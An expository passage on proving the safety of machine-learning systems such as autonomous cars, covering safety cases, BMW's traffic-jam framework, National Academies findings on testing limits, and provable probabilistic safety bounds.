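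Medical images are easier to reuse than recorded drives. A developer can run an updated model on the same 30,000 stored scans in a few hours, whereas a recording can't show what would have happened if the new software had braked earlier. But if developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on those scans, the scans are no longer an independent test.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

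A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Academies give the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. Waymo evaluates each new release before putting it on the road, then uses the crash record to check whether its methods worked.

BMW's 2025 framework shows how the parts can fit together. The system it covers drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. The argument begins with a limit on risk that would make the car safer overall than human driving. Engineers then:

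1. list the scenarios in which the car could behave dangerously;
2. design redundant sensors and controls for each one;
3. measure the component failures and estimate how often each scenario occurs;
4. combine these figures with injury models in a simulation;
5. test which inputs have the greatest effect on the estimated risk;
6. monitor the cars after release.

This structure lets someone challenge a particular step instead of the whole conclusion. If the simulated risk depends heavily on how often spray blinds two sensors, BMW knows to collect more data on that. The published numbers are only illustrations, so outsiders can judge the method but not BMW's actual level of risk.

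A safety case can't be more certain than its assumptions. Return to the three sensors, and suppose there is a 10% chance that joint failures really do happen once in 5,000 encounters. The overall estimate is then

0.9 × 0.000011 + 0.1 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.00003,

nearly three times the original figure. Most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

The National Academies' 2025 findings suggest that such doubts are common in machine learning. Engineers can test a detector for unfamiliar objects by holding back some objects during training, but the result is valid only if those objects represent future surprises, which nobody can check before release. Mathematical proofs of a network's behaviour cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and don't scale to large networks, so engineers must rely on testing. The report concludes that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical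 standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events.

It recommends that one team write the test requirements and another collect the test data, and that each scenario have its own accuracy target. To verify a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of 100 scenarios, engineers would need to run about 3 million tests without a failure, and they would have to stage many of the rarer scenarios.

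### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues propose a goal between ordinary testing and a proof that a system never fails. They consider the latter impractical for a car or household robot, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. They would instead prove that

E[f(x)] < θ,

where the average is over all the scenarios x that the system will meet, and θ is an agreed limit. Developers would start with a limit they can prove and lower it as the system improves.

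The limits cited for different machines require very different amounts of evidence. A test of 30,000 items can be enough to show that a robot that handles objects fails no more than once in 10,000 items. Butler and Finelli showed that the aviation limit is far too strict to verify by testing.

The proof would still depend on knowing how often each scenario occurs. He and his colleagues would learn this from data where possible, such as data on weather or how other people drive. Where people may react to the machine, they would assume the worst reasonable behaviour. This is more cautious than ordinary simulation, but if the distribution of scenarios is wrong, the proof won't apply to the real world. Their paper sets out a research programme and doesn't claim to have proved any car safe.

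They also simplify by setting f(x) to 1 for every failure, so a scrape counts as much as a death. They note that the approach extends to other values. If f(x) measured severity, the average would be an expected harm. Limiting that expected harm would be harder, because a few very severe scenarios could dominate the average.

### Making the claim easier to prove

Reducing severity can make a system's safety easier to demonstrate, because milder errors can be allowed more often, and a higher allowed rate takes less testing to verify. BMW's framework gives the example of a system that keeps a car in its lane. A violent steering error could be fatal even if the driver is holding the wheel. Engineers can prevent this with a simple limit on steering force, which needs no machine learning and can be verified by ordinary methods. The remaining errors are gentle enough for the driver to correct, so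 one every 1,000 hours may be acceptable. By the rule of three, about 3,000 hours of driving without such an error would show that the system meets this rate.

Anyone who treats severity as fixed cannot use this option and must prove the much lower rate for the violent error. But the example works only because a driver can correct the gentle errors. In BMW's newer system, the driver may be looking away. Its speed limit of 60 km/h makes crashes less severe, but a pedestrian hit at that speed still has about a one-in-four chance of dying, so BMW has to show that its car would very rarely hit someone who walks into a traffic jam.
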